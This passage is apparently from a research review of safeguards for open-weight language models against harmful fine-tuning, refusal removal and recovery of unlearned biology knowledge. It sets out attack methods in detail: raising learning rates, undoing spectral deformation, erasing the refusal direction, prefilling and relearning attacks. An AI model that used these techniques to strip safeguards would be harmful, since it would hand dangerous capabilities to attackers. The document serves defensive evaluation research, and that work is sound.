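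Two related methods use different means to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. SDD (self-degraded defence) trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text on an unrelated harmless subject. Later training it to give the harmful answers instead should also damage its general ability to follow instructions. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation.

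### Slowing the attacker down

Other defences try to make harmful fine-tuning so slow that the attacker gives up, and their developers usually report how many steps the safeguard survived. A simple case shows how little that number can mean. Suppose the attacker's loss depends on a single weight θ:

L = ½ × 0.01 × (θ − θ*)²

Here θ* is the value the attacker wants, and 0.01 is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is 0.01(θ − θ*), so each step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 0.01η. At a learning rate of 0.1, that factor is 0.999, and the attacker needs about 4,600 steps to close 99% of the distance. At a rate of 10, the factor is 0.9 and about 44 steps are enough. At a rate of 100, the attacker reaches θ* in one step. Training diverges only above a rate of 200, where each step overshoots so far that the distance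 grows.

The attack at a learning rate of 0.1 was slow because the loss was flat, and a flat loss lets an attacker raise the learning rate safely. A developer who tested only the 0.1 rate would miss this and report resistance to thousands of steps.

Real defences show the same pattern. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1 8B on dangerous biology at several learning rates. At the lowest rate, the TAR model scored only 31% on WMDP after 510 steps. It passed 60% after an average of 126 steps at five times that rate, and after an average of 66 steps at ten times that rate. The RepNoise model scored 47% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but passed 60% after 40 steps at five times that rate. None of the earlier defences in the comparison withstood fine-tuning at every rate tested.

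A defence that relies on making fine-tuning slow therefore has to make high learning rates unusable. Ordinary gradient descent applies one rate to all the weights, so the direction with the highest curvature limits how high that rate can be. If the example had a second weight with a curvature of 10,000, any rate above 0.0002 would make that weight diverge. At a rate of 0.0001, the first weight would need about 4.6 million steps.

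### Spectral deformation

Spectral deformation (SpecDef) creates steep directions like this without changing what the model computes. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor α and inserts a layer beside each matrix to shrink the result by the same factor.

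In a model that computes y = 2x, SpecDef with α = 10,000 would replace the weight 2 with two weights, w = 20,000 and c = 0.0001, so that y = c·w·x. The output is the same, but changing c affects it 20,000 times as much as changing the original weight did. If the loss is ½(y − target)² and x is 1, the curvature rises from 1 for the original weight to w², or 400 million, for c. The highest stable learning rate falls from 2 to 0.000000005. At rates that low, the updates are too small to have any numerical effect.

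Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef with α = 10,000 to five layers of a Llama-3.1 8B model that had already been trained with another method to unlearn dangerous biology. Fine-tuning diverged within ten steps at all five learning rates tested, and the WMDP score stayed at about 20% or below. Three optimisers that take curvature into account also diverged once α was large enough. Preparing gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds, and scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point.

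The factor α has to be large. With α = 10,000, some attacks on Llama-3.1's refusals still succeeded, and every run diverged only when α was raised to one million. A factor that is too small can help the attacker, because it makes the gradients larger without making training unstable. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

An attacker who recognises the defence can undo it. In the example, he only has to multiply c by w to get 2 again. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a more general limit. Under standard assumptions, a defender can raise curvature without bound only through the weight matrices. An attacker can then replace each layer that stretches its input by a large factor with several layers that stretch it less, such as three factors of 100 instead of one factor of a million. Using k layers in place of one reduces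 the largest singular value to its kth root, while the size of the model grows only in proportion to k.

They tested this on a model with 360 million parameters. With α set to ten million in every layer, reversing the defence took about ten times as many parameters. The attack then needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6, and 7.5 seconds per step instead of 2.7. The extra memory and time are modest for a model of this size, but a tenfold increase in parameters would be a real obstacle with the largest open models. Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing optimisation can prevent accidents and deter attackers with few resources, but cannot guarantee security.

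### Training for longer

*A Few Steps Further* changes the length of the attack instead of the learning rate. The developer must choose a defence before release, but the attacker can decide how long to train after seeing the released weights. Training the defence for longer is therefore not enough reason to expect it to outlast the attack.

The paper surveys 15 defences and argues that each one protects the model only against a limited kind of attacker. Some keep the model refusing when its weights or activations change by up to a certain amount. TAR, Booster and CTRAP prepare the model for a short simulated attack. RepNoise disrupts the activations that harmful text produces in the released model, and SEAM makes the gradients measured at the released weights oppose each other. Nothing maintains these properties after release. With SEAM, for example, each step the attacker takes moves the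 model away from the released weights, and the gradients may not stay opposed.

To test the argument, the team applied six defences to four chat models of seven to eight billion parameters. Besides SDD, CTRAP and Booster, they tested Vaccine, which trains a model to refuse under perturbed activations, as well as VAA and an unlearning method, which both perturb the weights. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. Using three learning rates gave 72 attacks on defended models. At 21 points in each attack, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT on 1,000 requests and utility with 600 multiple-choice questions.

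Harmfulness on StrongREJECT was higher at the end than at release in all 72 attacks, by an average of 0.372. The smallest increase was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most attacks, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences caused little delay.

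The table shows four cases at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | Utility at release | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 7B | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | at most 0.069 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

Vaccine failed completely here, because the attack made the model both more harmful and more useful. CTRAP was meant to make the model collapse, but it reduced the attacked model's utility by only about seven points. VAA worked better: the attack made Qwen3 less capable, and Zephyr's harmfulness stayed low at every learning rate. But a developer using VAA would have released a version of Zephyr with utility 24 points below the undefended model's 66.4%.

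Each attack used a single random seed, although Qi and colleagues had shown that results for RepNoise and TAR vary widely between seeds. The team also built its own versions of the defences and had to adapt the unlearning method to protect refusals, because its developers had designed it to remove biological knowledge. The six defences did not include SEAM, TAR or RepNoise, so the study doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that long attacks made SEAM models collapse.

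*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) casts doubt on SEAM. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1 8B on data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. The attack succeeded on 73.4% of requests against SEAM, 50.4% against TAR and 76.6% against the undefended model. Wang and colleagues had used twice that share of harmful examples against SEAM on Llama-2, and the model's harmfulness score had stayed at 9.5. The two teams used different models and judges, and Kuo and colleagues trained their own copy of SEAM on a different dataset. They also didn't report the model's utility after this attack, so the fine-tuning may have damaged the model, as SEAM is designed to ensure.

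### Removing refusals without training

SEAM and TAR are both designed to resist an attacker who follows gradients on harmful examples. The main experiments by Kuo and colleagues instead erase the refusal direction from the weights without any fine-tuning. This attack follows no gradient, so it does not trigger SEAM's trap.

Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions of the edit for Llama-3.1 8B, which differed in where and how strongly they removed the direction. They counted a request as answered if any of the 96 edited models gave a harmful answer. On requests from BeaverTails, this raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR.

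The scoring favours the attacker, because the rate without an attack comes from one attempt per request and the rate with an attack comes from 96. The extra attempts also compound the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, 62% of requests would count as answered after 96 attempts even if every answer were safe. The real effect is probably smaller, because mistakes on the same request are unlikely to be independent. Kuo and colleagues therefore also report attacks that try only a few edits, chosen either at random or by how well they worked on a separate set of requests.

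| BeaverTails attack success rate | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 5% |
| One edit, picked at random | 4% | 5% |
| One edit, picked by earlier success | 58% | 6% |
| Ten edits, picked by earlier success | 70% | 15% |
| All 96 edits | 73% | 26% |

One well-chosen edit to a model defended with SEAM makes it answer more than half of the requests, so SEAM's weakness does not depend on how successes are counted. With TAR, one edit achieved almost nothing on this benchmark, and the 26% figure depends on the attacker having many edited models to choose from.

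TAR did worse on other sets of harmful requests. On AdvBench, removing the direction succeeded on 62% of requests for TAR and 96% for SEAM. On HarmBench, the SEAM figure was 93%, but the paper gives both 33% and 77% for TAR in what it describes as the same search, and doesn't explain the difference. The TAR model was also much less capable before the attack, scoring 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the original model. A single edit changed these scores by at most 1.5 points, so the attacker loses very little capability.

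Prefilling usually had less effect. Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening for every request, which raised SEAM's rate on Llama-3.1 8B only from 2% to 6%. On a small Qwen model, however, it raised the rate from 1% to 34%, above the undefended model's 27%.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against such attacks in an appendix to the published version of their paper, although Kuo and colleagues write that nobody had done this for these safeguards. Removing the refusal direction succeeded on 98% of requests against SEAM and 99% against the undefended Llama-2. When Wang and colleagues added 500 training examples in which the model explains its reasons at length before refusing, the success rate fell to 36%. Longer refusals are meant to spread the signal to refuse over many tokens, which should make it harder to remove.

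*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, found similar weaknesses in three other models: Llama-3.2 1B with a self-destructive safeguard, Qwen3.5-9B, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. Combining malicious system prompts with prefilling substantially increased the rate of harmful answers, as did removing refusals from the models' internal representations. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights separately before releasing a model.

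### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues also propose a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training. At regular intervals, ART computes a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It removes the direction at that layer in a copy of the model and computes the gradient that would make harmful answers less likely in that copy. It then applies this gradient to the original weights, a shortcut that TAR also uses. A second loss trains the unedited model on safe answers. ReFAT simulates the same attack on the activations instead of the weights.

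A developer can add ART to a model that already has another defence. The table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails after the refusal direction is removed.

| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 1B with ART | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 8B with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other defence | 93% | 49% | 99% | 65% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 98% | 78% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 83% | 67% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise the reductions as 10 to 20%, which roughly matches the percentage points gained when ART is added to SEAM or TAR. It helped more on its own, and on both models ART alone resisted the attack better than any combination did. (The Llama-3.1 figures for SEAM and TAR are higher than those in the budget table because this experiment used a different judge.)

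ART by itself offers no protection against fine-tuning. The fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1 8B had a success rate of 76.8% with ART and 76.6% without any defence. Combining TAR with ART lowered it to 43.0%, the lowest figure in the comparison. On Gemma, ART alone made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Adding ART to the TAR model, however, reduced such refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

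These results come from tests against the same kind of edit that ART simulates during training. It removes one direction at one layer at a time, and Kuo and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who removes several directions or edits many layers at once.

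## Unlearning dangerous knowledge after training

Abliteration and the other attacks on refusal work because the model's weights still contain the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. If it succeeds, a small edit to the weights can still disable refusal, but it can't restore thousands of facts about pathogens.

A tester can check whether unlearning has worked by fine-tuning the model on text that doesn't contain the facts it was meant to forget, or by changing its activations without any training. If the model can then answer questions about those facts, they were still in its weights.

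### RMU and the WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WMDP questions and an unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, which cost more than $200,000. Openly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms a component of dangerous knowledge. The team also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr 7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones.

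RMU needs a forget set, which contains text on the dangerous subject, and a retain set of harmless text. For biology, the forget set consists of research papers. The retain set is a collection of Wikipedia articles, because RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common. For each token t, let a(t) be the activations of the original model at one chosen layer, and a′(t) the activations of the model in training. Let u be a random vector of length 1, which stays the same throughout, and c a constant. The two losses, averaged over tokens, are:

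- forget loss, on dangerous text: ‖a′(t) − c·u‖²
- retain loss, on harmless text: ‖a′(t) − a(t)‖²

Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. The forget loss pulls the activations on all dangerous text towards the same large, meaningless vector, and the retain loss keeps the activations on other text where they were.

Suppose each token's activations are two numbers and c·u is (6, 8). A dangerous token starts at (1, 2), so its forget loss is 5² + 6², or 61. An update that moves it to (5, 7) lowers the loss to 2. If the same update shifts a harmless token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.1), the retain loss is 0.02, but with α at 1,200, the value used for Zephyr, it adds 24 to the total loss. A large α therefore heavily penalises even slight damage to harmless text.

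An earlier version of RMU steered the activations towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues later found that the direction didn't matter and that the effect came from making the activations large, which stops the later layers from processing them. RMU also changes the weights of only three neighbouring layers, so whatever the rest of the network stores about the subject stays there. This is one reason to doubt that RMU erases much.

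Measured by test scores, though, RMU worked well. The table gives each score before and after RMU. Guessing yields 25% on WMDP.

| | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| MMLU | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

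Although the drop in MMLU was small, the losses in neighbouring subjects were larger. Zephyr also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the developers wanted to keep. When they used RMU to remove law from the same model, its score on jurisprudence, which it was meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. They did not try to remove chemistry because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that one token from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can make a model treated this way misbehave, much as a trigger word sets off a backdoor.

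Li and colleagues tested unlearned models for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers on their activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance at picking the right answers. They also tried the GCG attack, which got an answer out of the ordinary Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The GCG test used one prompt from each of the two subjects.

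However, an unlearned Mistral 7B recovered its score when the team fine-tuned it on the computer-security forget set. The team had designed RMU for closed models, whose provider can apply it after all other training, and stated that it does not prevent relearning in open models. Because this attack used text on the removed subject, it can't show whether the knowledge had survived unlearning or the model had learned it again from that text.

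### Recovering knowledge without teaching it

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these two possibilities in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They count unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data largely unrelated to the missing knowledge.

They tested three versions of Zephyr 7B: the released RMU model, one trained with NPO (negative preference optimisation, a general unlearning method), and one trained with DPO to refuse questions on the dangerous subjects. The refusal model is a baseline for judging how much unlearning improves on refusal training. The table gives scores on WMDP biology, where the original model scored 64.4%.

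| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the answer from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| An adversarial string before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a few selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten permitted texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

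The first attack reads an answer from each layer's activations. It failed against RMU, which is consistent with the results from Li and colleagues' classifiers. RMU does remove the answers from the activations, but the other attacks show that the weights can still produce them. One of these attacks deleted only 0.9% of the RMU model's weights. Another, a variation on the attack by Arditi and colleagues, removed a separate direction at each layer and restored the full score without changing the weights.

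Ten texts from the retain set closed 92% of the gap between the RMU model and the original, compared with 80% for the refusing model and 66% for NPO. The texts therefore reversed RMU more completely than refusal, even though RMU was meant to go deeper. The retain set covers general biology, which is related to the questions, but ten documents are too few to explain the recovery.

Multiple-choice scores may overstate what an attacker gains. Łucki and colleagues found that some adversarial strings restored normal conversation in the RMU model, though its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The strings that raised the test score most didn't always do so. The caveat doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which left the RMU model's MMLU score slightly higher than before.

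In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split the facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, fine-tuned the model on one group and tested it only on the other. The facts were independent, as people's birthdays are, so learning one group should not have helped the model guess the other. Even so, the attack recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning. An attacker who knows part of a subject could use this method to recover the rest.

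Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more robust for facts taught by fine-tuning than for facts learned in pretraining. Many studies test unlearning on invented facts taught by fine-tuning, so their results may overstate its robustness for dangerous knowledge, which models learn in pretraining.

In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Model Through Targeted Relearning Attack*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained an unlearned model on public medical articles, and it again gave harmful information about biological weapons. In another experiment, training on public, general information about the Harry Potter books led a model to reproduce passages from them word for word. The Harry Potter result is hard to explain as new learning because, while a model might infer a fact about a virus from related biology, it couldn't infer the exact wording of a novel from a description of the plot.

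### What else could explain a fast recovery

Fast recovery after unlearning suggests that the knowledge was still in the model, mainly because the fine-tuning data don't contain the answers. Speed alone is weaker evidence, because a capable model also learns new material quickly. The natural comparison is a model that never saw the material and receives the same fine-tuning.

Some of the recovery may have more ordinary causes. The training texts may overlap with the test, which could happen with biology papers but not with the split that Deeb and Roger used. Fine-tuning may also repair a general skill that unlearning damaged, such as picking a letter in a multiple-choice test. A model with no relevant knowledge would still score 25% after such a repair, but one that knows ordinary biology can rule out some wrong answers and may answer some WMDP questions outright. Part of the recovered score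 could therefore reflect knowledge that the developer never wanted to remove. In that case, a score near 25% after unlearning would be a sign of suppression, since a model that had lost only the dangerous facts should score somewhat higher.

None of this explains the verbatim passages, or an attack that restores the whole score without training. It is less safe to infer from slow recovery that the knowledge is gone, because recovery time does not depend only on how much information is left in the model. TAR, for instance, resisted some attacks by making fine-tuning unstable.

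### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of that period in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3 8B and saved the model at eight points during training with each method. Including the released TAR model, they had 65 models.

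Five of the methods appeared earlier: RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, RepNoise, TAR and circuit breaking. GradDiff raises the prediction error on forbidden text while keeping it low on permitted text. ELM trains the model to write as someone ignorant of the subject would. PB&J edits activations with projections chosen to worsen performance on forbidden text and little else.

The team attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. Of the other six, one perturbed the embeddings, one perturbed the activations, one deleted the least important weights, and three fine-tuned the model, including one that used harmless Wikipedia text.

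To rank the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues used an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP − fall in utility) / (original WMDP − 25%)

Utility is a weighted average of MT-Bench (50%), MMLU (25%) and AGIEval (25%), another exam-style test. A perfect method would score 1. Circuit breaking lowered WMDP by 44 points and utility by 1, so it scores (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. TAR lowered WMDP by 42 points and utility by 38, so it scores (42 − 38)/45, or 0.09. The table shows the best version of each method.

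| | WMDP before attacks | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 | 0 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
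| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 | 0.09 |

Tampering reversed more than 30 points of unlearning for every method that left the model usable. TAR resisted the tampering, but its models often could not write fluently, so Che and colleagues give it little credit. That may be a little harsh, because they simulated about 3,200 attack steps in their own TAR training, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues had used 48,000. However, the comparison also included the model that Tamirisa and colleagues released.

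In the table, circuit breaking has the best unlearning score, which ignores attacks, but it did worse than RMU after tampering. *Deep Ignorance* nevertheless cites this paper as showing that circuit breaking is the most tamper-resistant method. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU didn't help in these experiments, although Sheshadri and colleagues had found that it slowed relearning.

Che and colleagues write that they undid the unlearning within 16 fine-tuning steps and with at most 128 examples, though their appendix lists runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The shortest attack, a single update on 64 texts from the permitted biology set, raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on ordinary biology can't have taught the model most of a specialist subject. GCG needed far more computation than fine-tuning and usually achieved less.

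### How far one attack predicts another

Che and colleagues also used the 65 models to test whether the results of some attacks can predict the results of others. They recorded how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's WMDP score. Three combined measures accounted for 89% of the variation in these increases, so the attacks were far from independent.

The success rates of the prompt attacks were closely correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so a model that resisted one usually resisted the others. Perturbing embeddings or activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless data also tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers did not fit this pattern, and results differed a good deal even among its variants. The best prompt attack raised the GradDiff model's score by two points and the best tampering attack raised it by 42, so someone who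 had tested only prompts would have called the model secure.

Fine-tuning was more useful as an upper estimate of how well prompt attacks could do. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private attack that the researchers building the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A developer of a closed model could therefore use fine-tuning to estimate how bad an undiscovered jailbreak might be. Adding tampering results to four-variable statistical models modestly improved their predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation with the actual outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

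These figures come from 65 models that all derive from Llama-3 8B. Most are snapshots of the same few training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent cases. Success at raising WMDP scores also did not strongly predict how models did on the Institute's own biology evaluation. When the team repeated the study with nine models trained or altered for refusal behaviour, tampering again worked on all the safety-trained ones, but nine models were too few to establish whether it predicted the success of prompt attacks.

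### Newer methods and a re-test

Researchers still propose unlearning methods and score them much as Li and colleagues did. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which combines erasing knowledge with refusing, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which questions whether unlearning needs repeated tuning, both measure accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, starting from Zephyr 7B. Those scores apply to the model as released. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, the six methods that kept the model fluent scored 24% to 32% before the attacks and 57% to 71% after. An unlearning method for open weights therefore needs at least a low WMDP score, and it must also be tested for relearning.

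*probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, re-tested six unlearning methods by removing directions from the models' activations. Models treated with RMU or a variant of it recovered substantially, as in earlier work. The NPO model regained 64% of its lost accuracy, and the IDK-AP model showed some recovery. Removing random directions had no such effect, so the recovery was not a side effect of disturbing the model. GradDiff and a variant of NPO showed no confirmed recovery, but this does not establish that they erased the knowledge. GradDiff also seemed robust to prompt attacks in the study by Che and colleagues, until they fine-tuned the model.

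### Distilling the unlearned model into new weights

If unlearning changes a model's behaviour but leaves the knowledge in its weights, one remedy is to replace the weights while keeping the behaviour. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* using distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher.

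One experiment explains why ordinary unlearning fails. Researchers took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate a model that had never acquired it, which is the best target an unlearning method could have. The imitation was good, but a little fine-tuning still brought the ability back. Matching the behaviour of a model that lacks the ability is evidently not enough to remove it, because training can produce that behaviour through small changes that leave the mechanisms behind the ability in place.

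When the student started from random weights instead, it learned the teacher's other abilities and was much harder to retrain in the unwanted one. Random weights don't contain the unwanted ability, and the student learns only from the unlearned teacher's outputs, which don't show it.

Training a student model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the team developed a compromise called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs). It unlearns the material with an existing method, partly overwrites a copy of the resulting model's weights with random noise, and then repairs the copy by distilling the unlearned model into it. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer, so the developer can choose how much compute to spend on protection.

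At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires checking every document. UNDO saves compute only for a developer who already has a trained model, because it is done in addition to the original training.

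UNDO matched perfect filtering in small models on artificial tasks, in which the team removed a language or a type of arithmetic. These are much easier to separate from other knowledge than dangerous biology is from medicine. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, but that is a weaker result than matching a model that never saw the material. Casper and colleagues suggest that methods applied after training may face a fundamental limit on how deeply they can remove some kinds of knowledge. UNDO's results don't refute this, because its strongest setting repeats most of the training.

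## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Before training a model, a developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model has nothing to unlearn. *Deep Ignorance* is the main test of this approach in language models. A team from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

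### Filtering half a billion documents

The training data contained about 500 million documents, so the team needed a filter that spends almost no computation on most of them. It has two stages:

1. A keyword search flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A language model had extracted these terms from the biology papers that Li and colleagues collected for unlearning.
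2. A classifier, which is a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads each flagged document and decides whether to remove it.

In one test, the keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier can return many of the irrelevant ones to the training data.

The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong version removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used more scientific text. The weak version added the classifier in the final phase only, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 5.0%.

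Using both stages throughout would add an estimated 0.83% to the computation for training one model. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, and training took about five days on 128 of them. A developer who was not already planning to train a model would also have to pay for the training. The team's contract for all its training runs came to $476,000.

### What the models knew before any attack

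The biology questions in WMDP are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models given only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. The team therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also used a version that hides the options from the model and compares the probability it assigns to each answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

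| | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, easily guessed questions removed | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. They did better when they could see the options, perhaps because they could rule some out using ordinary biology. To check whether the filtered models were simply unfamiliar with this kind of test, the team trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

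The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable either. It scored 43.0% on the 868 questions, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. That is only 18 points above chance, so the filter could remove at most 18 points, and it removed eight or nine. The team had only enough money to train the models to a modest level, so the experiment does not show how well filtering would work in a model that would otherwise know the subject well.

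### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For the main attack, the team fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 papers about the forbidden subject, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. By comparison, Qi and colleagues had attacked TAR for up to 1,000 steps. The baselines were unfiltered models with circuit breakers, alone or combined with latent adversarial training.

The filtered models resisted this attack better than the baselines, and the team reports a more than tenfold improvement over existing methods. Most unlearning methods fail when the model is fine-tuned on unrelated text, but fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology left their scores on dangerous biology unchanged. The same fine-tuning quickly undid the circuit breakers.

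The team stopped at 10,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much fine-tuning a filtered model would need to match an unfiltered one. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate from the reported running times that the longest attack in the experiment costs about $50. They conclude that anyone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. However, the filtered models resisted that attack, so a full recovery might cost more.

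*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that either approach takes little computation, and expects the data to be the harder part. Based on the cost of building WMDP, it suggests that a comparable set of documents might cost tens of thousands of dollars. This is only a rough guide, because the cost of WMDP also included the test questions, and the fine-tuning documents are published papers. On the other hand, material that would help to build a weapon is probably harder to find and to check.

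### Attacks that filtering does not stop

One attack on the filtered models' internal activations was surprisingly effective at raising their scores on multiple-choice questions, but it didn't help when the options were hidden. The team searched for a perturbation that made a model answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied it to the rest of the test. They suspect that it improved the models' guessing, since knowledge of the subject should have raised scores with or without the options.

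A more serious limitation is that filtering does not stop a model from using documents in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. The team points out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But a model might still help by explaining a technical paper to a reader who can't follow it.

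Circuit breakers complement filtering because they disrupt the model's processing of dangerous text, wherever that text comes from. Models with circuit breakers failed to answer the questions even when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model also made it more resistant to the activation attack and to prompts containing 16 solved examples, and may have made it slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

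No model withstood being fine-tuned and then asked questions with the abstract supplied. This is probably because fine-tuning disables the circuit breakers and the abstract provides the knowledge left out of the training data.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but it often raised scores on other tests. The false papers may have made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, and so better at guessing.

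Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler addition to filtering. They regularly interrupted training on filtered data to do gradient ascent on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At one billion parameters, this took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

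### The same approach in models of DNA and proteins

Some open-weight models work with biological sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2, for example, predicts DNA one letter at a time. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, so that it would be of little use for designing such viruses.

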